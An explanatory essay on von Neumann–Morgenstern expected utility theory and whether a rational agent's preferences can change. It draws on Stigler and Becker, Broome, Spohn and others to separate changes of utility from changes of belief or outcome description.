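# Can a von Neumann–Morgenstern rational agent change its preferences?

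## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says about preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under risk, where the results of options are uncertain but have known probabilities. Its central result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. According to the theorem, an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it assigned a number to every possible result and preferred the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. This assignment of numbers is the agent's utility function, and an agent whose preferences meet the conditions is called VNM-rational.

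Economists usually take an agent's utility function as given and work out what the agent will do. Whether the function itself can change is a less familiar question, and people disagree about it. Some think a VNM-rational agent would never adopt new aims, because its present aims would fare worse if it did. Others think it could have excellent reasons to, since people treat an agent according to what they believe it wants. Some also suspect that in most apparent changes, the agent is applying the same function to new information or a new bargain. How far the theorem settles these questions depends on exactly what it is about.

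### Outcomes, lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about in one way things could turn out. The essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* starts from a complete description of the world, past and future included, and keeps exactly the information that matters to the agent. In one of its examples, a parent with one old car and two children does not mind which child gets the car but would rather toss a coin than pick. For this parent, "the younger child got it after a toss" and "the younger child got it because I picked her" are different outcomes, so a description that records only who ends up with the car is incomplete.

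A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with probability 1, and the prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries. A preference is a comparison between two lotteries: the agent prefers one of them, or it is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the four axioms in their modern form, which in words come to this:

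- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Faced with a week in Cardiff and an even chance of Amsterdam or Bangkok, it never has to answer that it cannot compare them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. An agent that ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk ranks tea above milk.
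- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain, so even death does not outweigh every gamble.
- Independence: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, it keeps that order when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third thing. An agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee likes a coin toss between tea and milk at least as much as a coin toss between coffee and milk.

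Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms differ from the modern list, and none of them is called independence. They wrote the axioms for what they called abstract utilities, and they treated two things as the same item if the agent is indifferent between them. Swapping one for the other inside a lottery therefore changes nothing, which is a large part of what independence adds in the modern version. They also stated as an axiom that a gamble over gambles is worth the same as the single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. Textbooks now either list this separately or build it into the definition of a lottery.

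Real people break these axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people choose the 33% chance of $2,500. Independence rules out that pair of preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide between two alternatives, as completeness requires. A VNM-rational agent is therefore an idealisation, and conclusions about its capacity to change do not automatically apply to people.

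### The theorem and what its numbers mean

The theorem runs in both directions. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … ≥ q₁u(o₁) + q₂u(o₂) + …

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the outcomes, the p's are their probabilities under L, and the q's are their probabilities under M. Each side of the inequality is an expected utility.

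The theorem's second clause, on uniqueness, matters more than the first for the question of change. If u represents the agent's preferences, then a function u′ also represents them if and only if u′ = a·u + b for some positive number a and some number b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, because they measure the same temperatures with a different zero and a different size of degree.

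The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how utilities can be derived from preferences, using an agent who ranks a holiday in Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. We can set the utility of Cardiff to 1 and Amsterdam to 0, since the uniqueness clause permits any two numbers in the right order. Suppose the agent chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam with probability 1 − p. It prefers the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, so by continuity it is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 3/4, Bangkok is exactly as good as a lottery with expected utility 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0, so u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

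If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, the same indifference gives Bangkok a utility of 3/4 · 5 + 1/4 · 1 = 4. This second function is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same agent. The number 4 depends on our choice of scale, but on either scale Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, because the agent's preferences determine that proportion.

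An agent's utility function therefore changes only if the agent ranks lotteries over the same fully described outcomes differently. Rescaling the numbers leaves that ranking the same, so it doesn't count as a change. Suppose that a year later the same agent gives up Bangkok for only a 1/2 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative. If the three holidays, fully described, are still the same, its utility function has changed. It still ranks Cardiff first and Amsterdam last, so someone who saw it choose only between destinations it was sure to get would not have noticed the change.

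The utility function is a compact way of writing down the agent's ranking. It does not measure pleasure, and the theorem does not imply that the agent calculates averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### One ranking at one time

The axioms apply to preferences an agent holds at a single time. Transitivity, for example, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C at a given time to prefer A to C at that time. An agent that prefers tea to coffee on Monday and coffee to tea on Tuesday violates no axiom, provided each day's preferences satisfy the axioms on their own. The switch could count as a violation only under a further principle that connects preferences at different times. Money-pump arguments, in which a trader leads an agent through a series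 of swaps to a certain loss, are one attempt to supply such a principle.

The axioms also do not restrict where a ranking comes from. They constrain the shape of an agent's preferences, as a commenter on the essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* wrote. A ranking that came from upbringing, a head injury or an engineer's decision can satisfy all four axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed when outcomes happen, but in that discussion they did not ask whether the individual will go on having the same preferences. The "events" over which their individual has preferences are future events, and they noted that people may also compare events in different periods of the future. They called this an unnecessary complication for their purposes and avoided it by placing every event at the same standardised moment, preferably in the immediate future. In a footnote, they added that the matter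 has interesting and "extremely obscure" connections with the theory of saving and interest. Elsewhere in the chapter, they remarked that an analysis of individual behaviour may well have to start with economic statics, and their treatment of utility is static in this sense.

One consequence, which the book does not draw, is that anyone measuring an agent's preferences has to assume they are stable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected to obtain an individual's preferences reproducibly by "mere questioning", and the holiday example shows how many questions that could take. Answers given over an afternoon can be combined into one utility function only if the preferences stay the same all afternoon. Inconsistent answers could mean either that the agent violates the axioms or that its preferences changed partway through.

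Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that their utility numbers cannot be compared between people, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The same holds for one agent before and after its preferences change. If its utility function changes from u to v, the theorem provides no common scale for judging whether the agent is better off with v. One can assess how well things go according to either function, and the two assessments may disagree.

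Some writers use the term "VNM-agent" for something much stronger. In a footnote to *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon stipulates that she means an entity with a fixed utility function, which always chooses whatever gets it the most expected utility, and she adds: "Stably. Forever." By this definition, a VNM-agent can't change its preferences unless something interferes with its physical circuitry. The stipulation suits her purpose, which is to ask whether capable minds would all tend towards this pattern or whether it is one stable pattern among several. But she writes that she knows of no mathematics for how such an agent would keep parts of its own processor from being taken over by new goals. The permanence is part of her definition, and an argument from the four axioms to an agent that never changes would have to add it as a further assumption.

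### Utility as a description and utility as a cause

The claim that the agent behaves "as if" it maximised u is compatible with two views of what u is, which Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls behaviouristic and mentalistic. On the behaviouristic view, common among economists, a utility function merely represents the agent's preferences. On the mentalistic view, which most philosophers hold, utilities are psychologically real. Okasha thinks the mentalistic view is better for describing how people choose, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behaviouristic one.

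The behaviouristic view is usually criticised for explaining nothing. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lays out the argument that if preference is simply whatever choice reveals, an agent's preference cannot be cited as the cause of its choice, because the two are not distinct. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the view, arguing that even people who want everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in decision-theoretic models behaviourally.

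Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two meanings of "the agent prefers A to B". It can mean that the agent would choose A if offered the choice, or that A is better than B according to the agent's present beliefs and desires. The two can differ because the offer itself gives the agent new information. If somebody offered you a choice between peace in Syria for certain and a lottery between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano, you would have to revise many of your beliefs about the world before answering, and your answer would reflect the revised beliefs. Schwarz concludes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern method derives utilities, at best, from preferences in the second sense. An agent's choices are then sometimes poor evidence of those preferences.

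The mentalistic and behaviourist views differ about changes of utility function, but less than it first appears. On the mentalistic view, an agent could keep its old function while acting for years exactly like an agent with another one, and there would be a fact about which function it had. A behaviourist who looked only at the agent's actual choices would have to deny this, because when utility is defined over whole histories of the world, some function fits any record of choices. But most behaviourists mean dispositions to choose, including what the agent would do if nobody were looking or if pretending stopped being useful. An agent that only pretends to have a new function differs in those dispositions from one that has it, even if the two have behaved identically so far. The definition of change given above concerns the ranking of lotteries and can be used on either view.

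### The promise game

Much of the interest in changing one's utility function comes from dealings with others, and a two-move game shows why. Alice first plays Nice or Mean. If she plays Mean, the game ends. If she plays Nice, the agent decides whether to reward her.

| What happens | Utility to the agent | Utility to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays Nice, the agent does not reward her | 3 | −1 |
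| Alice plays Nice, the agent rewards her | 2 | 1 |

These numbers are utilities, calibrated like those for the holidays. The agent's utility of 2 for Nice with reward means that it finds this outcome exactly as good as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of Nice without reward and a 1/3 chance of Mean. Since outcomes are full descriptions, the agent's 3 for Nice without reward already accounts for any embarrassment it feels at being ungrateful. The two columns have separate scales, so the agent's 2 can't be compared with Alice's 1. Both players know all the numbers and know that the other is VNM-rational. They play once, and nobody outside the game enforces anything.

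Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. If Alice has played Nice, the agent gets 3 by withholding the reward and 2 by giving it, so it withholds. Alice can predict this, so she expects −1 from Nice and 0 from Mean, and she plays Mean. Both get 0, although Nice followed by the reward would have given the agent 2 and Alice 1.

The agent can promise beforehand to reward Alice, and sincerely want her to believe it, but once she has played Nice, it still prefers not rewarding her (3) to rewarding her (2). If the agent minded breaking its word, "Nice, no reward, promise broken" would be an outcome with a lower number, and the two would be playing a different game. Intelligence doesn't help the agent either, because the problem is that Alice correctly predicts what it will do.

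Now suppose that the agent's utility function changed before its move, so that it ranked Nice with reward above Nice without reward, and that Alice knew this before she moved. She would expect a payoff of 1 from Nice, so she would play it. The agent would then reward her and get 2 by its original utility function, instead of 0. The agent would therefore do better by its original preferences if they changed before it acted.

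This change in the agent's preferences raises three separate questions. The first is whether the change is consistent with the axioms. It is, because the agent's ranking before Alice moves and its ranking afterwards can each satisfy all four axioms, and no axiom relates the two rankings.

If the agent can choose to replace its utility function, it has to evaluate that option like any other, using the function it has at the time. In this game, the change is worth 2 to it if Alice responds and nothing if she does not. In a different game, the change might leave it much worse off by that function. An argument that some agent would never choose to change its preferences may be sound and still not show that change is impossible, because an agent's preferences can change without its choosing it.

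The remaining question is whether an observer such as Alice could tell that the agent's preferences have changed. She does not need certainty. If she assigns probability p to the agent rewarding her, her expected utility from Nice is p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1, which is better than Mean whenever p is above 1/2. But an unchanged agent would also like her to believe that it has changed, because it could then withhold the reward and get 3, which is more than a changed agent's success is worth by the original utilities. Anything an unchanged agent could easily say or do to seem changed is therefore weak evidence that it has changed.

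## Telling a change of utility from a change of belief or description

An observer can be wrong about a change of preferences even when nobody is pretending. Suppose a colleague who has always taken the train to work starts driving. She may have come to enjoy driving, or she may have heard that the trains will run late all month. Or she may only ever have wanted to arrive by nine, in which case "she prefers the train" was always a poor description of her preference. People who doubt that utility functions change usually explain such cases by new beliefs or better descriptions. These explanations are easy to find, so it matters what finding one would prove.

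### Derived and fundamental preferences

Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket in each hand and lets you choose one. You have no reason to prefer either. Then you learn that the left-hand ticket has this week's winning number, and now you want that one. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2024) uses this case to distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. Your preference for the left-hand ticket is derived, because it rests on another preference (for winning over losing) and a belief (that this ticket wins). A fundamental preference rests on no other preference. Your fundamental preferences stayed the same, since you wanted to win all along. Other writers call derived preferences extrinsic and fundamental ones intrinsic.

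Your preference for the left-hand ticket "rests on" your wish to win in two senses. The wish, together with the belief, makes it the case that you want that ticket, and it also justifies your wanting it. Strohmaier and Messerli expect these two relations to coincide in a well-functioning mind. Which preferences are fundamental can vary from person to person. One believer wants to do good, and obeys God because she thinks God commands what is good. Another wants to obey God, and does good because she thinks God commands it. They will behave alike as long as both believe that God's commands and the good coincide.

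*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker whose friends nag her. She decides that a peaceful and healthy life matters more to her than cigarettes and gives up, although she still craves them. After some months, the craving has turned into an aversion. Cadilhac and colleagues count the aversion as a change of intrinsic preference without any change of belief. An observer would have seen her not smoking both before and after the aversion developed, and could have noticed the change only by finding out whether she would smoke if her friends stopped minding.

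A change of utility function, as defined earlier, is always a change in fundamental preferences. The lotteries have stated probabilities and their outcomes are fully described, so an agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on its beliefs about the world. Everyday preferences usually do depend on such beliefs, because when people compare tickets, jobs or universities, they mix what they want with what they expect.

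### One decision, two explanations

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the mixture with a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying takes effort. She assigns a utility of 20 to making the effort and getting in, −10 to making the effort and failing to get in, and 0 to not applying. She thinks her chance of acceptance is 0.4, so applying is worth

0.4 · 20 + 0.6 · (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

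and she applies.

If she comes to think that her chance is only 0.3, applying is worth 6 − 7 = −1, so she doesn't apply. If she still thinks her chance is 0.4, but the utility of getting in falls from 20 to 10, applying is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and again she doesn't apply. Somebody who sees only that she has dropped her application can't tell whether she now thinks her chance is lower or values getting in less. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the same observations.

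Lotteries with stated chances can separate the two explanations. Suppose we offer her a choice between not applying and a lottery in which she makes the effort, gets in with probability p and otherwise fails. We tell her what p is, so her own estimate of the university's decision doesn't matter. With the original utilities, she is indifferent when 20p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3, whether she thinks her real chance is 0.4 or 0.3. If the utility of getting in has fallen to 10, she is indifferent when 10p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/2.

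| | Utility of getting in | Her estimate of her chance | Value of applying | Stated chance at which she is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 0.4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| After a change of belief | 20 | 0.3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| After a change of utility | 10 | 0.4 | −2 | 1/2 |

We can infer from the move to 1/2 that her utility function has changed, but not that getting in has become less attractive. The utilities 10, −10 and 0 represent the same preferences as 20, −10 and 5, because multiplying the first set by 1.5 and adding 5 gives the second. On the second scale, getting in is still worth 20, and staying out has become more attractive. Her choices are equally consistent with both descriptions.

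This works only if "getting in" describes everything she cares about. Suppose the course could turn out good, with utility 30, or poor, with utility −10. If she thinks it is good with probability 3/4, getting in is worth 3/4 · 30 + 1/4 · (−10) = 20. If she then reads a bad review and lowers that probability to 1/2, getting in is worth 10. The stated chance at which she is indifferent moves from 1/3 to 1/2, exactly as if her utility function had changed, although only her beliefs have. To tell the difference, we would have to offer her lotteries that also state the chance of a good course. Someone who believes that preferences never change can always suggest that the outcome descriptions left out another such feature.

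### The case that tastes never change

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker built a research programme on such suggestions. The title of their 1977 paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. They take it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone, whereas people usually take it as advice to stop arguing once they find that they like different things. Stigler and Becker propose to explain all widespread or persistent human behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, without assuming that tastes differ or change.

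Stigler and Becker mainly distinguish what people buy from what they want. In their model, households use goods, time and skill to produce "commodities". The utility function ranges over these commodities and stays fixed, while the cost of producing each one varies with a person's circumstances and past. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. On Stigler and Becker's account, the commodity is music appreciation, and listening builds the skill that produces it. An hour of music therefore yields more appreciation to an experienced listener than to a beginner. This makes appreciation cheaper for the experienced listener, so he consumes more of it, as people do with other things when their cost falls.

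Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and each experience of it reduces the user's capacity to produce more. Suppose a dose yields ten units of euphoria at first and four after a year. A user who wants euphoria almost regardless of its price might go from one dose a day to two, which gives eight units. Heroin use has doubled and euphoria consumption has fallen, but the user's taste for euphoria has not changed. On this view, addiction results from a demand that responds little to price. Stigler and Becker infer that taxes or arrests that make heroin more expensive will have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use.

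For fashion, the commodity is social distinction. A person gains it by adopting early what others will approve of later, and loses it when others catch up, so the clothes that produce it have to keep changing. Stigler and Becker use this to explain why fashion concentrates on visible, short-lived goods, with more of it in furniture than in housing and none in pistons. They also expect people in rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even with identical tastes, because each person's spending on distinction forces others to spend more.

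An economist who may assume a new taste whenever she likes can explain any behaviour, and Stigler and Becker call such assumptions a "convenient crutch". Their own account explains the change in behaviour and also has consequences for what people do beforehand. Someone with stable tastes who foresees what heroin will do to her counts those effects against it from the start, and may never try the drug for that reason alone. A young listener spends extra time on music partly so that she will enjoy it more later. If tastes simply changed, a twenty-year-old might not care at all about what she could enjoy at fifty, and would then have no reason to prepare for it.

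Strohmaier and Messerli object that heroin is known to interfere with the nervous system, where human preferences are realised, so it would be surprising if it left all fundamental preferences intact. They make the same point about brain damage, growing up and pregnancy. This is good evidence that fundamental preferences change, but it doesn't settle the heroin case, because damage to the nervous system could equally reduce the capacity for euphoria while leaving fundamental preferences intact. To decide between these explanations, we would have to offer the user lotteries over stated amounts of euphoria, health and money, before and after the change. Nobody can do that, since economists infer the amounts of euphoria from the behaviour they want to explain.

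Simplicity doesn't clearly favour stable tastes either. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares a model in which only information changes with one in which prior beliefs can also change and one in which fundamental desires can change as well. He notes that the assumptions about beliefs needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as assumptions about changing tastes, and no better supported by evidence. The heroin model assumes an unobserved commodity and a particular kind of demand for it, while the rival explanation assumes only that taking the drug makes people want more of the drug.

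Stigler and Becker claim less than their title suggests. They write that their thesis is an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic, that it can't be proved directly, and that economists should judge it by its usefulness. In their conclusion, they call it "trivial" because it only recommends applying standard economic reasoning as widely as possible, though they add that this is a demanding challenge. Even if the thesis were true of every human being, that would be a discovery about humans, and it would not follow that a VNM-rational agent can't change its utility function.

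### A utility function that fits any behaviour

A more general argument applies to any agent and doesn't depend on facts about people. Let an outcome be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does, and let the utility function assign 1 to the history that occurs and 0 to every other. If nothing is left to chance, the agent has maximised this function at every moment. If chance plays a part, we can instead define the function from the agent's policy, the rule that specifies what it does in each situation it may face. A history gets 1 if the agent follows its policy throughout, and 0 if it departs from it anywhere. Following the policy then has an expected utility of 1, and any departure has an expected utility of 0.

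Suppose an agent drank tea until it was hit on the head and has drunk coffee ever since. A utility function over histories can assign 1 to those with tea before the blow and coffee after it, and this function is the same before and after the blow. Such a function can be constructed for every possible agent, so "the utility function never changes" is true of every agent described this way.

Any agent can be described as having a permanent utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does, because this description excludes no behaviour. For the same reason, the description doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do. In the promise game, Alice needs to know whether the agent will reward her if she plays Nice. Learning that the agent has this utility function doesn't help her choose, because the function assigns 1 to whichever the agent will do, reward her or withhold the reward.

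The function also misdescribes the agent's preferences. It assigns 0 to almost every history, which implies that the agent is indifferent between those histories. For example, it implies that an agent that has never had to choose between losing a finger and losing an arm doesn't care which it loses. A utility function has to represent the agent's whole ranking, including lotteries it will never face. The construction fits only what the agent did, and many other functions fit that equally well.

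Adding dates to outcomes is a more modest version of the same idea, and often a sensible one. A utility function can assign a high number to tea on Monday and to coffee on Tuesday. Whether this removes an apparent change depends on the agent. Imagine two people who both drink tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. On Monday, a café lets each of them order Tuesday's drink in advance. The one who orders coffee already ranks coffee on Tuesday above tea on Tuesday, so a single utility function over dated drinks fits her choices on both days. The other orders tea, and on Tuesday asks to swap it for coffee. If she has learnt nothing about the drinks in the meantime, her utility function has changed, because she now ranks the same dated outcomes the other way round. Adding more dates to the outcomes can't remove this change, because those dates are the times at which things happen, not the times at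 which someone holds a preference.

Without advance orders or something like them, the change might be undetectable. Economists who study changing tastes distinguish naive choosers, who plan as if their present tastes will last, from sophisticated choosers, who predict their later tastes and plan around them. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give sufficient conditions under which both would choose the same plan for consuming a single commodity over time, and a utility function with unchanging tastes would represent that plan. A person whose tastes change but who meets those conditions could therefore have the same plan as somebody whose tastes stay the same.

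The opposite mistake is to see a change where there is none. At a fruit market, Beatriz trades some of her oranges for grapes, and a few minutes later trades grapes for oranges, ending up with as much of each fruit as she started with. Alphonso, who likes grapes better than oranges, tells her she is irrational and someone could exploit her until her grocery money runs out. She replies that she wants fruit that will keep for more than a week, and has been trading away whatever will spoil sooner. Alphonso described the outcomes by kind of fruit, but every trade was an improvement when the outcomes are described by how long the fruit will last.

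Alphonso could also have concluded that her preferences had changed between the trades. Without knowing what she counts as an outcome, he can't tell whether she is irrational, has changed her preferences, or has been consistent throughout. But unlike the function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does, her explanation could turn out to be false. If she now trades grapes that will last a fortnight for oranges that will rot by Thursday, something is wrong with her explanation.

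### What may count as an outcome

One could try to rule out the empty construction by limiting which differences between outcomes a utility function may take into account. John Broome has argued that decision theory needs such limits for reasons unrelated to preference change. His essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) examines the view, named after David Hume, that no individual preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Moderate Humeans accept this but add that some patterns of preference are irrational.

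If outcomes may differ in any way one likes, transitivity forbids nothing. Someone who swaps A for B, B for C and C for A seems to violate it, but the cycle disappears if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different outcomes. Any cycle can be removed this way. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome argues that moderate Humeanism is therefore unsustainable. To keep transitivity from becoming empty, one has to say that some differences don't justify a preference, which means that some individual preferences are irrational.

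*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate view against this argument. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so the theory doesn't determine whether a given description is legitimate. That seems right as an account of the theory, and it makes what the agent cares about the natural limit on which descriptions are legitimate. Beatriz cares how long her fruit lasts. Hardly any agent cares whether its actions match the complete list of its actions, so a function built on that list is not its utility function. The drawback is that applying the axioms requires knowing something about the agent that the axioms can't supply.

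Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, examines a proposal to include the causes of preferences in the description of outcomes. Serge-Christophe Kolm had proposed in 1972 that if two people's preferences appear to differ, something must make them different, and that we should include this something in the object of their preferences. Everyone would then turn out to have the same preferences. If we applied this method to one agent at two times, the agent's preferences would never count as having changed. Whatever altered them, such as an injury or aging, would become part of the outcome, and a single utility function would cover both times.

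Broome's example is a person whose preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on her age in years (t):

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e

At 30, she gives comfort a weight of 0.3 and excitement a weight of 0.7, and at 70 the weights are reversed. Since there is only one formula, one might say that she has a single, unchanging utility function over comfort, excitement and age.

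If so, we should be able to read off how she ranks different ages. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, the formula (using natural logarithms) gives 3.81 at age 30 and 3.97 at age 70, so she would seem to like being old. Now multiply it by 100/t:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) · log e

At any given age, this multiplies the function by a positive constant, so V represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement as U. But V gives 12.70 at age 30 and 5.68 at age 70, so now she seems to like being young. Neither result is evidence of how she feels about age, because the formula contains a separate ranking of comfort and excitement for each age, and each ranking has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The semicolon before t marks age as a cause of her preferences rather than something she has preferences about, and Broome warns against mistaking it for a comma.

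Something that causes a person's preferences, such as growing old or the amount of whisky she has drunk, can also be an object of them. Broome argues that the two roles remain distinct. In his model of addiction, yesterday's whisky strengthens the drinker's preference today for whisky over bread, but she may not care today how much she drank yesterday. Broome calls it a fantasy to think, as Kolm seems to have thought, that contemplating a cause as an object frees one from its influence. Being an academic has caused Broome to value contributions to knowledge, and he still values them when he imagines living as a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values.

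Broome's argument shows that a single function over comfort, excitement and age is more than a list of changes only if the thirty-year-old already ranks possible lives at seventy as the seventy-year-old will. It doesn't show that every apparent change is real. If she wants comfort for her old age, one function may be enough, as it was for the person who ordered coffee in advance. But if she wants excitement at every age and will later want comfort, her preferences change, even if we know the cause.

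### Information that changes a person

The distinction between derived and fundamental preferences assumes that some preferences are fundamental, which Richard Bradley has questioned. In a 2017 book that Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, he considers the game theorist Ken Binmore's notion of an intrinsic preference, one that nothing we could learn would change. Bradley thinks that even basic preferences fail this test. People want wealth, good looks and health, but not if these would make others envious enough to kill them, and even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

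Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a preference is fundamental, in their sense, if it rests on no other preference, even if learning something could change it. If every preference rested on another, the chain would either go on forever, which is impossible in a finite mind, or lead back to its beginning. A person who prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance, has justified neither preference. Everyday justification usually ends somewhere, for instance in a liking for the smell of old books.

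The definition of a change of utility function avoids most of this dispute. "Wealth" and "wealth with murderous neighbours" are different outcomes, so a person can want one and not the other without changing her mind. Bradley's examples show that the preferences people ordinarily mention are about incompletely described outcomes, but they leave open whether a person's ranking of completely described outcomes can change.

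Strohmaier and Messerli offer a case in which new information seems to change a person's utilities. An outgoing person receives a letter telling her that someone she loved has died, and the shock takes away her taste for social events. The person who learnt which lottery ticket would win gained a reason to want that ticket, because the information connected it with something he already wanted. The letter, by contrast, causes the outgoing person to want different things without telling her anything about parties.

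We can turn this into a test. Suppose that a week before the letter came, we had asked her to rank two fully described evenings, one with friends and one alone, in a world where this person had died. A rational agent who merely learns something moves to the preferences she already had on the supposition that it was true. If she would have chosen the evening with friends then but chooses the evening alone now, merely learning of the death can't explain the difference. If she would already have chosen the evening alone, her utility function may not have changed at all.

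A believer in fixed preferences could reply that the letter also taught her what grief is like, so the two evenings weren't fully described when we asked. Strohmaier and Messerli report that the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List object to this strategy in general, on the grounds that it keeps preferences fixed only by requiring people to have beliefs and preferences about far more things than is psychologically plausible. Dietrich and List's *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) describes alternatives by many features, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. The agent's preferences can change when different features come to motivate it, even if it has learnt nothing.

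The objection from psychology has less force against an idealised agent. A VNM-rational agent ranks all lotteries over the outcomes in question, however many there are, so it isn't implausible that it ranks evenings described in every detail of grief. But then it must also have ranked them before the letter came. If it ranks them differently afterwards, its utility function has changed, and a change in information alone can't explain the difference.

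An agent may also learn of an outcome she didn't know was possible. Cadilhac and colleagues imagine someone who has never heard of turmeric and prefers fish to soup. One day she eats a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to fish. They regard this as a revision of her intrinsic preferences, and Strohmaier and Messerli's definition also counts gaining a preference as a change. On the definition used here, she has extended her utility function if she still prefers fish to soup without turmeric, because she has ranked a new outcome and kept her ranking of the old ones. If she now prefers soup without turmeric to fish as well, the function itself has changed.

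### When the utility functions are known and something is still missing

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009) that even if we solved the identification problem and knew an agent's beliefs and utilities at every stage, we would still lack something we need. He considers people who foresee that their preferences may change and must decide what to do about it. The usual models of these decisions are trees in which each point of choice belongs to a stage of the person with its own probabilities and utilities. Spohn calls them global decision models, and he describes pairs of situations that have the same tree but seem to call for different choices.

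One pair of cases concerns beliefs. A patient has an even chance of having a disease, and a cheap test has an even chance of showing whether he has it. A forgetful traveller knows that his train leaves at either eight or eleven. He can write both times down, or he can risk remembering only one of them in the morning and being sure of it. Obviously the patient should take the test and the traveller should write down the times. With accurate probabilities, the two cases have different trees, and the ordinary theory gives the right advice in both. Spohn gives them the same tree and the same numbers, which are correct only if whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. This holds for the test, but the traveller may well forget the real departure time and remember the wrong one.

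Spohn's pair of examples about utilities is harder to dismiss. In the first, you see a holiday in a beautiful brochure one evening and think it well worth €3,000. You can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it, with an even chance that you will no longer want it. In the second, you are about to walk down a street of hawkers whose goods you think aren't worth even €5. You can resolve to ignore them, or listen, with an even chance that they will talk you into wanting to buy. In both examples, assign utility 1 to the choice you now prefer (booking the holiday, or buying nothing from the hawkers) and 0 to the other. By your present utilities, resolving now is worth 1, and staying open to change is worth 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2. Yet many people would sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers. Both examples have the same decision tree, probabilities and utilities, so no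 rule that uses only these can recommend both choices.

Spohn suggests that the models leave out whether the person regards the later standpoint as superior or inferior to the present one. She expects to judge better after a night's sleep and worse after ten minutes with the hawkers. Cadilhac and colleagues think the models go wrong by attaching utilities only to final results. In their view, the person has a standing preference against being impulsive, which favours sleeping on the holiday decision and ignoring the hawkers.

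Someone who believes in fixed preferences could treat the holiday as a case of learning. Your feelings tomorrow would then be evidence of how much the holiday is really worth to you, while your feelings after listening to the hawkers would be evidence only of their skill. Spohn admits that finer models might separate his examples in some such way, but he expects that one could then construct subtler examples in which the problem returns. The traveller's memory can at least be checked against the timetable, but there is no similar check on whether the holiday is worth €3,000 to you. If your utility function differs in the morning, you can't use either function to establish which of them you should trust.

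## Preferences that change without being chosen

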